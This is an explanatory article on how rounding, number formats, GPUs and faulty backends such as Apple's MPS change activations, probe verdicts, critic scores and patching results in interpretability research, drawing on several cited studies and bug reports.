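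The activations from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Chauhan calls them nearly identical, but for two vectors of equal length, this similarity means that the distance between them is about 20% of their length. That distance is about 20 times the effect of changing the batch size in bf16.

The probe nevertheless performed about the same in both formats, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.72 with 4-bit weights and 0.74 in fp16. On a set of unanswerable questions, it was 0.44 with 4-bit weights and 0.43 in fp16, both indistinguishable from chance.

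The agreement on the trivia questions is more informative than the agreement on the unanswerable ones. A probe that detects nothing will score near chance in any format, and only 36 of the 500 responses to the unanswerable questions counted as correct, so those estimates are imprecise. The choice of layer also had a much larger effect on those questions than the format did. In fp16, a probe on layer 8 reached 0.63. Chauhan trained a separate probe for each format, so the experiment shows that the information survived compression, but not that a probe trained on one format would work on the other.

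### Probes that read generated text

However, these differences can change the text a model generates. After a batch-size change in bf16, Khatri found that the first generated token differed for 2.1% of the texts, and by the 20th token the two runs had different tokens for 25% of them. In fp16, these figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In fp32, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model showed a difference.

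The table separates texts on which the two runs had the same tokens at every recorded position from texts on which they had diverged.

| What changed between the runs | Texts on different tokens at the 20th token | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at the 20th token, matching texts | Verdicts changed at the 20th token, diverged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none diverged |
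| Batch size, in fp16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 0.24% | 12.9% |

Across all pairs of runs, verdicts at the 20th token changed on 12.9% of the diverged texts. On the matching texts, 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed at each of the three generated positions. Diverged texts made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for roughly 96% of the changed verdicts at the 20th token.

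Khatri concludes that the probe is robust, unlike its input. The last column of the table supports this. It shows that once the text had changed, the probes' verdicts changed at a similar rate whatever had caused the text to change. The number format mainly affected how often the model wrote something different.

The rate of changed verdicts among diverged texts rises from 3.75% at the 5th generated token to 12.9% at the 20th, probably because only a third of these texts had diverged by the 5th token, rather than because verdicts become less stable as two texts drift apart. Khatri counts a text as diverged if the runs differ at any recorded position, so the group includes texts even if they diverged only later. If all the changed verdicts at the 5th token came from the third that had diverged, the rate among them would already be about 11%.

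Rounding changes a language model's next token more often than a probe's classification because the token is selected from some 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often almost tied, whereas a probe is trained to separate two classes. When both outputs were computed from the same prompt activations, changing the batch size in bf16 changed the next token 15 times as often as it changed the probe's classification.

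The probes classified diverged texts about as accurately as matching ones, with an average difference of less than 0.2 percentage points at the generated tokens. Their errors on the two versions of a text also appeared to be related. At the 20th token, where the probes were right about 88% of the time, they labeled the two versions differently for 12.9% of the diverged texts. If the errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 21%.

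Still, the reviews and messages and their correct labels had not changed. A researcher who uses activations at generated tokens to learn something about the prompt will get a different answer for about one in eight diverged texts, whether the probe or its input is at fault. Khatri's results therefore strongly support the view that the differences are usually harmless for prompt tokens. For generated tokens, they support it only if both runs process the same text, which a researcher can arrange by feeding one finished text through the model in each setup.

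### How accuracy hides changed verdicts

At the 20th token, a probe's accuracy differed between two runs by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of its verdicts changed. In a test set of 1,066 reviews, that means the number of correct answers differed by about 3, while about 29 verdicts changed.

In a task with two classes, every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or creates one. If 16 of the 29 create mistakes and 13 correct them, only 3 fewer reviews are classified correctly. When more verdicts change, a larger share of them tends to cancel out. A single changed verdict always alters the accuracy, but if 100 verdicts change and each is equally likely to help or hurt, the number of correct verdicts typically changes by about 8. This fits Khatri's finding that the number of changed verdicts was 2 times the net change in correct verdicts at the prompt and 9 times at the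 20th token.

This cancellation protects any summary of a probe's performance over many inputs. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved the other way, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points on average. A researcher who reported one such number per model would have reached the same conclusion from either run. But a researcher looking for what the misclassified texts have in common would have a partly different set of texts in each run. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how many individual verdicts change, and not just the accuracy.

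### Harder tasks and nearest neighbours

Khatri's tasks were easy. At the last prompt token, the probes classified about 86% of the film reviews and 98% to 99% of the text messages correctly. On a harder task, more scores would lie close to the threshold, so the same rounding errors would change more classifications. Khatri expects this for safety probes, which have to catch harmful requests among difficult inputs while raising very few false alarms. The experiment offers slight evidence that difficulty matters, since accuracy at the generated tokens changed by an average of 0.36 points on the reviews and 0.20 points on the text messages, which were easier to classify.

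The generated texts were also only twenty tokens long, so rounding was much less likely to change a word than in the long chains of thought that Yuan and colleagues studied. Because Khatri trained each probe only once, there is no way to compare the effect of rounding with the variation from retraining the same probe with a different random seed. If retraining alone moved accuracy by a full point, a shift of 0.47 would hardly matter.

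Some methods are more sensitive than probes. One is nearest-neighbour search, which researchers often use to find the inputs whose activations are most similar to those of a given input, for example to group related prompts. Khatri listed the ten nearest neighbours of each text in two runs and measured the overlap as the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on either. After a batch-size change in bf16, the overlap averaged 0.95 at the last prompt token. Replacing one neighbour out of ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so the average corresponds to one replacement in a little over a quarter of the lists. This probably happens because many texts are almost equally far away, so a small error can reorder them.

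At the 20th generated token, the overlap fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, depending on the model. Changes in the generated text can explain nearly all of this drop. If a quarter of the texts move far from their old neighbours, their neighbour lists have nothing in common between the runs, and the other texts' lists lose a quarter of their entries. The average overlap is then 0.45. A researcher who clusters activations from generated tokens could therefore get noticeably different clusters even for texts that did not change.

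The broad arrangement of the activations was more stable. CKA measures how closely the pattern of similarities among inputs matches between two runs, with 1 meaning the patterns are the same. It never fell below 0.995 at the last prompt token, but by the 20th generated token it had dropped to 0.64 when the two runs used different batch sizes in bf16.

### When the chip changes

Khatri's comparisons do not isolate the GPU's effect, because Llama and Qwen switched GPUs only when the number format also changed. In the transfers that changed both, accuracy at the prompt changed by at most 0.38 points, less than the 0.47 observed when the GPU stayed the same. This doesn't show that changing the GPU helped, because the format changes on a single GPU all involved bf16, the noisiest format, while about half of those across GPUs involved only fp32 and fp16.

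However, the activations suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of changing the GPU. They differed by 0.16% in Llama and 0.11% in Qwen between fp32 on the A100 and fp16 on the L4, a comparison that changed both the format and the GPU. Changing only the batch size, in fp16 on the L4, made about as much difference. Unless the effects of the format and the GPU cancelled, the change of GPU cannot have moved the typical activation by much more than these percentages. The limit applies to two NVIDIA chips running the same software, and extending it to other manufacturers would be risky. AMD's TF32 mode, for example, has a small negative bias, a known exception to the rule that errors have no consistent direction.

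Xu and Chen (2026) compared two GPUs more directly in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a study of harnesses (the prompts, token limits and answer-reading rules that surround a model). They ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090 and again on an RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA card with the same chip architecture. Both runs used batch-invariant kernels and a temperature of 0, so neither batch size nor random sampling should have made a difference. Still, 58% of the model's outputs contained different tokens on the second card.

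Xu and Chen had tested three hypotheses on each of three sets of questions, and all nine conclusions stayed the same. One hypothesis, for instance, was that switching off the model's reasoning step would lower accuracy by no more than 5 points compared with a more complicated setup. Each set contained between 527 and 3,942 test items, so many of the individual changes could cancel out, and a different sequence of tokens often leads to the same final answer.

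The study measured answers, not activations, so it provides limited evidence about interpretability results. If Xu and Chen had recorded activations at the 200th generated token, for example, many of those from the two cards would have come from different texts. Two cards of the same type can produce identical outputs. When a hosting problem forced Xu and Chen to switch to another RTX PRO 6000, they repeated 900 calls for each of three language models, and every output matched token for token.

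The remaining case compares a CPU with a GPU. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) studies a network that recognizes 35 spoken words. Its neurons add up their input over time and send out a pulse, or spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Dikmen made altered copies of 100 recordings, each with one unit of the input signal moved into a neighbouring 5-millisecond interval. The network predicted a different word for 25,820 of the 725,070 altered copies.

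Dikmen then ran all 25,820 altered recordings on both an AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, in fp32 with TF32 switched off. For each one, Dikmen took the largest difference between the CPU's and the GPU's scores for any word. The median of these differences was 0.0000014, and the predicted words agreed in 99.9% of cases. The main finding also held, since on both devices the same 13 recordings, all classified correctly at first, could each be pushed into an error by one of these tiny shifts.

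But the largest score difference was 1.19, more than 800,000 times the median. For scale, the scores of the 35 words for one recording add up to between 111 and 200. Such outliers probably occur because a rounding error can change whether a unit sends a spike, and a missing or extra spike affects everything that follows, much as a changed word does in a language model. A median doesn't reveal these outliers, so a researcher who wants to show that two devices agree should also report the largest difference.

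This test could only find predictions that the CPU changed back, because Dikmen did not rerun the roughly 700,000 altered recordings that had kept their label on the GPU. A separate comparison on 9,981 unaltered recordings avoids that problem, and the two devices disagreed on only 2 words. Processing those recordings on the GPU in batches of 256 instead of one at a time changed 619 words. The main reason was how the program handled batches, not rounding. It padded shorter recordings to a common length, and an error in how it rearranged the data let recordings in the same batch affect one another.

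## The view that the device is a real confound

A GPU can make the same rounding errors on every run, so a measurement may repeat to six digits on one GPU and give a different number, just as reliably, on another. Researchers will usually trust a number that repeats this closely, even though it may depend on the device. Some measurements also magnify small differences, so a tiny rounding error can change the result substantially.

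### Which changes leave a trace

*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that language models tested in dozens of setups almost always gave bit-identical results when the settings stayed fixed. Changing a setting often changed the numbers, but the new numbers were just as repeatable. The rounding errors can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the setup. Cankaya made similar comparisons using identical text in every setup, so that only the arithmetic could differ.

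The table combines the two sets of results. The last column shows whether a change is still recognizable when the two runs also used different GPU models, which adds its own rounding differences.

| Change in the setup | Changes the numbers on one GPU model? | Still recognizable across GPU models? |
|---|---|---|
| Another card of the same model | no | – |
| Other computations running on the GPU at the same time | no | – |
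| Whole layers placed on different GPUs | no | – |
| Batch size, reading prompts above about 4,000 tokens | no | – |
| Batch size, reading shorter prompts | usually | no |
| Batch size, generating text | usually | no |
| Each matrix product split between GPUs | yes | no |
| Attention algorithm | yes | yes |
| Quantization method, even with the same number of bits | yes | yes |

Placing whole layers on different GPUs is harmless because each GPU only passes its finished activations to the next. But splitting a matrix product between GPUs changes the order of addition, just as splitting it between the cores of one GPU does.

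The LessWrong post lists batch size as harmless whenever a model reads a prompt. Cankaya found that this holds only for long prompts, but Khatri's experiment used single sentences and text messages far shorter than 4,000 tokens.

The last column may also weaken Khatri's evidence that the differences are usually harmless. If switching GPU models hides the effect of batch size, the switch must have a comparable or larger effect. Khatri mostly varied the batch size, so those results may understate the effect of changing the GPU. However, the rough upper limit from Khatri's A100 and L4 runs suggests that this effect can be small.

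Moving to a new machine often changes the software too, and Cankaya found that differences from the chip, the kernels and the algorithms roughly add up. Cankaya attributes the 1–5% difference between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 to a library update that changed which kernels ran, and the error accumulated from layer to layer. This difference was generally larger than the effect of changing the batch size in Khatri's bf16 runs.

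A repeatable error is not necessarily a bias, because a GPU that always raises the probe score for one prompt may always lower it for another, and such errors tend to cancel across prompts. How well they cancel depends on how correlated they are. In *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), nearly half of the error variance in fp16 came from errors that moved together across different entries of the result. When a probe adds up such entries, the shared error may accumulate. But shared errors can also do less damage than independent ones. None of the 10,000 trials in that study changed a prediction, perhaps because an error that raises every candidate's score together does not change their order.

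### A protein study that gave a different answer

The main result of a study by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, published in October 2026, changed between two runs. The researchers wanted to know whether the later layers of ESM-2, a language model trained on a large collection of protein sequences, retain information about how mutations interact. The model's tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

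A mutation replaces one amino acid with another. Suppose that a protein's fitness, a measure of how well it functions, is 10. Either of two mutations alone lowers it to 9, but both together lower it to 5. If the mutations acted independently, the double mutant would have a fitness of 8, so the missing 3 points come from their interaction. The researchers measured a second-order interaction like this one with the formula

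$$E = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(f_{\text{both}} - f_{\text{first}} - f_{\text{second}} + f_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

which gives −0.75 in the example and 0 for independent mutations. A third- or fourth-order interaction is the part of the joint effect of three or four mutations that smaller combinations can't explain. A first-order effect is that of a single mutation.

The fitness data came from earlier laboratory measurements of GB1, a small protein, with mutations at four positions. The researchers grouped the variants into sets of 16, in which each position had either its normal amino acid or one particular replacement. They calculated the interactions in the fitness values for each of 8,210 sets, then applied the same formula to ESM-2's activations. This gave a vector of 2,560 numbers for each interaction at each of 31 stages, from the input to the last layer.

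To measure how closely these vectors matched the fitness interactions, the researchers trained small neural networks called critics. A critic receives a vector and a fitness interaction and outputs a number, T. It learns to make T high when both come from the same set of variants and low when they come from different sets. The dependence score is

$$D = \text{mean}(T)_{\text{matched}} - \ln\,\text{mean}(e^{T})_{\text{mismatched}}$$

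A score near 0 means the critic found no relationship. The score can fall below 0 on new data if the critic learned patterns that don't hold there.

Four positions form 15 possible combinations, from single positions to all four. With 31 stages, 15 combinations and 3 random seeds, the researchers needed 1,395 critics. For each combination, they calculated retention, which is the score at the last layer divided by the highest score at any layer. They averaged retention within each order, then subtracted the average for the first and second orders from the average for the third and fourth.

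| Interaction order | Retention, first run | Retention, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.960 | 0.933 |
| Second | 0.971 | 0.963 |
| Third | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| Fourth | 0.808 | 0.955 |
| Higher orders minus lower orders | −0.107 | −0.017 |

The first run suggested that ESM-2 loses more information about complex interactions than about simple ones. As a check, the researchers removed every set with a particular replacement at position 41, and the contrast grew to −0.184. They then retrained all the critics with the same code, data and seeds, and the contrast shrank to −0.017. The position 41 check could not have warned them of this change because they had done it in only one run.

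About four fifths of the change in the contrast came from fourth-order retention. Only one combination includes all four positions, so fourth-order retention depends on a single curve of scores across the layers. The third-order average hardly moved because changes within it cancelled out. Retention for positions 39, 40 and 41 rose from 0.788 to 0.953, while retention for positions 39, 40 and 54 fell from 0.929 to 0.781.

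The contrast also depended on how the researchers formed the mismatched pairs when they tested the critics. Three reasonable methods, applied without retraining to the same critics from the rerun, gave contrasts of −0.017, −0.011 and +0.015. The range of these values is about a third of the change between the two runs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues conclude that they do not know whether ESM-2 retains complex interactions less well than simple ones.

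### The same critic on two GPUs

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the cell (one combination of layer, positions and seed) whose scores differed most between the runs. They saved its input data, checked that the data were identical for every test, and trained the critic twice on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and twice on an H100.

| Training run | Dependence score | Training step with the best validation score |
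|---|---|---|
| First run, GPU unknown | −0.064 | 725 |
| Rerun, H100 | +0.623 | 900 |
| New test, V100, both repeats | −0.064 | 725 |
| New test, H100, both repeats | +0.623 | 900 |

The V100 reproduced the first run's score to every reported digit, and the H100 reproduced the rerun's. The critic found a clear relationship between activations and fitness on the H100 but none on the V100. A researcher who repeated the measurement on either GPU alone would have seen no variation and might have considered the result certain.

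The new tests used saved activations, so ESM-2 could not have caused this difference. The two GPUs only trained and tested the critic, so the difference came from the measurement. Interpretability researchers who save activations once and analyse them on several machines could run into the same problem, even though the activations are identical bit for bit.

Training can make a small rounding difference grow. Each step adjusts the critic's weights based on its current errors, so a small difference in the weights changes the next adjustment, and this repeats for hundreds of steps. The program then keeps the version that scored best on 245 validation sets. If two versions score almost equally well, a tiny difference can decide which one it keeps. In the full rerun, only 318 of the 1,395 critics had their best validation score at the same step as before. The researchers did not save the weights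 from the new tests, so it is unknown when the two training runs diverged.

Retention is also a sensitive summary of the scores, because it depends on the highest of 31 values. Suppose the true score is 0.50 at every layer, so retention should be 1. If error raises one layer's score to 0.58 and leaves the last layer at 0.50, retention drops to 0.86. Individual scores differed by 0.081 on average between the two runs. Averaging over three seeds should reduce such errors, but choosing the maximum favours layers with large positive errors.

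### How far one cell can take the argument

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues describe a hardware effect as a hypothesis. They selected the cell for its discrepancy, so it is probably not typical. Two matching repeats on each GPU don't rule out random variation between runs. The program didn't record the driver version on either GPU, so the drivers may also have differed. The two chips may have used different kernels, even with identical software versions. Another possible cause is TF32, which the H100 has and the V100 lacks, although it is off by default for matrix products.

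The first run's log does not include the GPU model. The exact match makes it plausible that the run used a V100, but a match in one cell is not enough to establish this.

The cell also does not explain why the contrast shrank. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the combinations, the cell belongs to positions 39 and 40. Retention for that pair rose from 0.959 to 0.987, which widened the overall contrast by only about 0.002. Most of the shrinkage came from the fourth-order critics, which the researchers have not yet compared on the two GPUs. They propose 72 further training runs to test whether other cells behave the same way.

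If training a critic is so unstable that any small disturbance can change the result, switching GPUs may have the same effect as choosing another random seed. The errors would then have no consistent direction, and averaging over enough seeds would remove them. This would make the device less of a special problem, but three seeds on each GPU would still be too few for a reliable comparison. Part of the difference between the GPUs could still look like a difference between the models or conditions under study, and repeating the same seeds would not reveal it.

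The result is compatible with Khatri's finding that probes are robust. Khatri trained each probe once and then changed the activations it received, whereas Rahimimovassagh and colleagues kept the activations fixed and retrained the critic. The type of probe probably matters too. A standard linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two training runs that start to diverge tend to reach the same result. A neural network has many possible solutions, and separate training runs can easily reach different ones when the critic has 2,560 inputs and only 7,352 training examples.

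### What model outputs add

Studies of how well language models answer questions in different setups also provide evidence, but it is indirect. An answer depends on hundreds or thousands of word choices, so accuracy can change a lot without a large change in activations at the prompt. Accuracy can also stay stable when the activations change, since many different activations can lead to the same answer.

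The experiments by Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that arithmetic alone can have a visible effect. According to the project page, *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by about 9% between setups in bf16. Switching to fp32 made the length of the model's answers constant, which would not have happened if the setups had used different prompts or sampling rules. Yuan and colleagues also used this result to build LayerCast, a tool that stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in fp32.

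However, like the variation in answer length, the 9% is not an estimate of the effect of GPU type alone. Benchmarks of competition problems can also be small, and on a set of 30 problems, 9% is fewer than three answers.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five inference programs with Hugging Face's transformers, a library that many researchers use directly. They ran the same fp16 model weights in each, one prompt at a time on an H100, always choosing the most probable word. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models locally.

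Most of this 16.6-point gap seems unrelated to rounding. Ollama added a special token to the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had set it to use their prompt unchanged. Another program, LMDeploy, did the same. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes words less probable once the model has used them. This can disrupt mathematical reasoning that repeats the same numbers and phrases. The table shows how the model's accuracy on GSM8K changed when the researchers altered one thing at a time.

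| Change | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ollama without its repetition penalty | +11.67 |
| Ollama without the extra start token | +7.35 |
| LMDeploy without the extra start token | +4.70 |
| Four programs without prefix caching | −0.47 to +0.46 |
| Six programs on an L40 instead of an H100 | −0.46 to +0.68 |

Prefix caching reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. It can change the order in which numbers are added, so it belongs with the numerical causes. The two corrections to Ollama add up to more than the original gap, so their effects must overlap if the gap is to close exactly. The other programs' scores indicate roughly how much of a gap remains without such defaults. Once LMDeploy stopped adding its start token, it and the three remaining programs were all within 0.23 points of transformers, or 3 correct answers out of 1,319 problems.

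Numerical differences had a larger effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, and correcting how LMDeploy breaks ties between words lowered it by the same amount. In fp16, two words can have the same score. PyTorch then picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picked whichever one its parallel computation returned. But GPQA has only 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of 7 answers. Pape and colleagues found no numerical setting that consistently helped or hurt.

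Their comparison of the H100 with the L40 comes closest to isolating the GPU. It covers two models in six programs, and accuracy changed by less than one point in all 12 cases. Accuracy fell in seven, rose in four and stayed the same in one. On the L40 alone, the choice of program changed accuracy by up to 17.2 points. Individual answers may have changed more often than these totals suggest, but the results give little evidence that a new NVIDIA GPU shifts benchmark scores in a consistent direction.

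The extra start token could still mislead interpretability researchers. Every later token can draw information from it, so it can change the activations at all of those positions. Because the start token is the same for every prompt, part of this change may be too, which could produce a constant offset of the kind that ordinary rounding rarely does. If a researcher ran Ollama on a laptop and another program on a rented GPU, the offset would appear whenever the device changed, and the researcher could easily blame the chip. Researchers who record activations usually need more access to the model than Ollama provides, but other software can also prepare prompts differently.

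Pape and colleagues also compared the programs' internal values at each layer. They found no single layer that caused the outputs to diverge. Small differences accumulated from layer to layer until the most probable word changed, which agrees with the gradual growth that Khatri and Cankaya measured.

Readers of published work often cannot check for such problems. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and identified 9,018 whose authors had run open language models. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the inference program. Almost a third of the papers whose code they could inspect on GitHub did not specify the software environment. When two such papers report different results for the same model, readers cannot tell from the published record whether both used the same software, let alone the same kernels.

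## When the backend or the number format gives a wrong answer

The view that hardware differences are usually harmless applies only to rounding. A backend can also compute the wrong thing because of a fault, and a number format can have too little range or precision for the values a model produces. In those cases one of the two results being compared is wrong, and evidence that rounding errors tend to cancel doesn't show that the difference is harmless.

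### GPT-2 on a Mac

TransformerLens is a software library that interpretability researchers use to record and replace activations. *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, issue 1178 on the library's public bug tracker, filed by pbalogh, reports that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave wrong outputs without warning on a Mac mini with an M4 chip.

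The test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", because John is the one giving. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and have used it so often that they know well what GPT-2 small should do with it.

They usually score the task with a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next word before the software converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's shows how strongly the model prefers Mary:

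$$\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) \,-\, \text{logit}(\text{John})}$$

A logit difference of 0 means that the names are equally likely, and a negative one means that the model prefers John. The same script gave these results on the Mac's CPU and on MPS, the backend for its GPU:

| | CPU | MPS |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
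| Logit difference | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most probable next word | "Mary" | "the" |

Mary was about 29 times as likely as John on the CPU, but John was more likely on MPS. pbalogh emphasizes this reversal, but the drop in the two names' combined probability, from 70% to about 0.01%, is more alarming, because their order hardly matters when both are that unlikely.

The program gave no warning, and its output contained no infinite or missing values. Low precision can't explain the wrong result, because the script doesn't set a 16-bit format and TransformerLens uses fp32 by default.

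### Why a wrong baseline ruins a patching experiment

About 100 activation patching experiments had run on the faulty setup by the time pbalogh noticed the problem. Activation patching swaps an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another.

For the sentence above, the second prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. The researcher runs the model on this altered prompt but inserts one activation from the original prompt. If the model then switches back towards Mary, that activation carried information about who should get the drink. A common score is the share of the original logit difference that returns:

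$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose L is +3.4 on the original prompt and −3.4 on the altered one. An activation that moves L from −3.4 to 0 recovers 50%. Now suppose a faulty backend gives an L of −1.0 on the original prompt and −1.2 on the altered one. An activation that moves L from −1.2 to −1.1 also recovers 50%, even though it changes L by only 0.1, and both results would have the same colour on a chart.

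Subtracting the baseline would remove the error only if the fault added the same amount to every run, but that amount may vary with the inserted activation. Measuring a new baseline on the CPU doesn't help, because the baseline and the patched runs would then come from different computations. All 100 experiments have to run again on a backend that works.

Saved activations might be worth keeping. If the fault occurs late in the model, those from earlier layers could still be correct, and a researcher could check them against a CPU run of the same prompts.

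### What caused it

The cause of the GPT-2 failure is uncertain. pbalogh attributes it to PyTorch, the library that TransformerLens runs on, and cites dozens of open reports of silent MPS errors in PyTorch's bug tracker. These errors involve operations such as indexing, random number generation and GELU, a function that GPT-2 applies in every layer. The script makes no random choices, so a random number fault could not explain the failure. Any of the other errors might, but the issue does not identify the operation that failed or the layer where the CPU and MPS results first differed.

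The issue is also a single report from one machine, so pbalogh's suggestion that the problem probably affects anyone running TransformerLens on a Mac goes further than the evidence. The issue reports 100% accuracy on the IOI task on the CPU and 0% on MPS, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, and the posted script tests only one. The issue also lists the operating system as "26.2 (Sequoia)", which mixes up two releases, because macOS 26 is called Tahoe.

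The operating system version may matter, because much of the software behind MPS ships with macOS. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a developer's report, describes models with attention layers that gave corrupted output or crashed on an M1 Mac after an upgrade, but worked on an M2 and on the M1's CPU. The report concerns Apple's Core ML software, not PyTorch. If the report is right, the same backend can be correct on one Apple chip and faulty on another, so "MPS" alone is too vague a description of a setup.

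A second TransformerLens user, mistovek016, had similar trouble with a different model. *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'* reports that always choosing the most probable next word produced gibberish, mostly in Chinese, on a MacBook but not on a rented NVIDIA GPU. *Bug-Tracker MPS issues* lists errors that developers of Inseq, another interpretability library, had run into years earlier when testing with MPS but not with CUDA or a CPU.

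Anyone who reads the generated text will notice gibberish, but a patching script may save only numbers, and a logit difference of −0.99 doesn't look wrong. Some MPS problems are obvious in any program. For example, PyTorch stops with an error when it reaches an operation that MPS lacks, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Users can avoid this error by telling PyTorch to run the missing operations on the CPU, but then part of a run labelled "mps" may have used CPU kernels.

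TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module* documents a function that picks the best available device. The function now picks MPS only if the user has set a special option and the installed PyTorch version is recent enough. The developers have not yet specified a minimum version because they consider none safe. Taken literally, these rules mean that the function never picks MPS. Users can still request MPS by name, but the library then prints a warning unless they have set the option.

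TransformerLens may use MPS by default once PyTorch has "the required bugfixes". As a step towards this, danra (2026) submitted an update in June 2026 that lets TransformerLens work with newer versions of PyTorch. The original failure is best reproduced with the versions pbalogh used, TransformerLens 2.17.0 and PyTorch 2.8.0. TransformerLens (2026) has since introduced a new way of loading models in version 3.0, so a test with the current release might run different code.

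### How memory layout can cause silent errors

Some known MPS faults arise from how computers store matrices. Memory is one long sequence of numbers, so a matrix with 5 rows and 3 columns normally occupies 15 consecutive places, one row after another. PyTorch sometimes departs from this order to save time. To swap rows and columns, for example, it leaves the numbers where they are and changes only the rule for finding each entry. If a kernel uses the normal order instead of that rule, it will read from or write to the wrong places.

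*Macbook M1 M2 mps acceleration with scVI*, a forum discussion about a biology package, includes an example of MPS computing the mathematical function lgamma incorrectly. The function equals 0 at 1, so applying it to a 5-by-3 matrix of ones should give 15 zeros. MPS returned this result when all 15 ones were stored in memory. When the user instead stored only five ones, one per row, and reused each three times, MPS returned 0 for the first five entries in row-by-row order and −0.0906 for the other ten.

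The last ten results would be wrong in this way if the kernel ignored the rule and read 15 consecutive numbers from memory, only five of which belonged to the matrix. The user also suspected a problem with how the software locates numbers in memory.

In *The bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using it*, Elana Simon (2025) describes a related fault in which the encoder of a sparse autoencoder never learned anything when trained on a Mac. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that interpretability researchers use to break activations into simpler features. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list.

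Simon had started the encoder as a copy of the decoder with rows and columns swapped, a common choice, and the copy kept the unusual memory layout. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights after each training step, used two MPS operations that could not write to a matrix stored this way. They wrote their results to a temporary matrix in the normal order, and PyTorch never copied them back. The encoder therefore kept its starting weights, while the decoder, stored normally, continued to learn.

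The training loss still fell at first, because the decoder was improving, and then levelled off too early. A badly chosen learning rate can produce a very similar curve. PyTorch 2.4 fixed the two operations, and storing the encoder in the normal order also avoids the problem. But a researcher who trained one autoencoder on an older Mac setup and another on an NVIDIA card could have wrongly concluded that the first model's activations were harder to break into features.

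### Numbers too large for fp16

The number format can cause a wrong answer even when the kernel is correct. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold. The computer replaces such a number with infinity. Later steps, such as dividing an activation by its own length, can then divide infinity by infinity, which has no defined answer. The computer records the result as NaN ("not a number"), and any calculation that uses a NaN produces another one.

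In the fp16 runs, the last three of the four recorded layers and the final logits were NaN for every text and batch size. These made up four of the five items saved for each of the four tokens, or 80% of the stored data.

The remaining 20% were finite numbers, but most of these were useless too. The software chose each next token from logits that were all NaN, so the generated text was meaningless, and so were the early-layer activations computed from it. Of the 20 items saved per text, only the early-layer activation at the last prompt token was both finite and based on the right input. A check for NaN alone would have missed three unusable items per text.

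Khatri excluded all of these runs. Other users had already reported the problem and traced it to Gemma's scaling up of token vectors before the first layer, combined with its large normalization weights. T5, an older Google model, had also overflowed in fp16. Gemma worked in bf16, which has a much larger range.

Overflow could do more damage to a study if it happened on only some prompts. Researchers often drop missing values, which in this case would remove the prompts with the largest activations. If harder prompts tended to produce larger activations, the hardest prompts would disappear from the fp16 data but not from the bf16 data, and the correlation between difficulty and any activation measure could change.

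### Steps too coarse in bf16

bf16 avoids most overflow, but the gaps between its numbers are wide. Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI, shows how much damage this can do. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, measured its loss in fp32 on a set of Wikipedia articles. The loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. It was 4.55 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

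In bf16, the loss reportedly rises to 6.68. Salishev and colleagues also restricted every attention head to its highest-scoring token, instead of letting it combine information from the whole text, and the loss in fp32 rose to 6.64. Rounding to bf16 would thus do about as much harm as removing nearly all of the model's attention.

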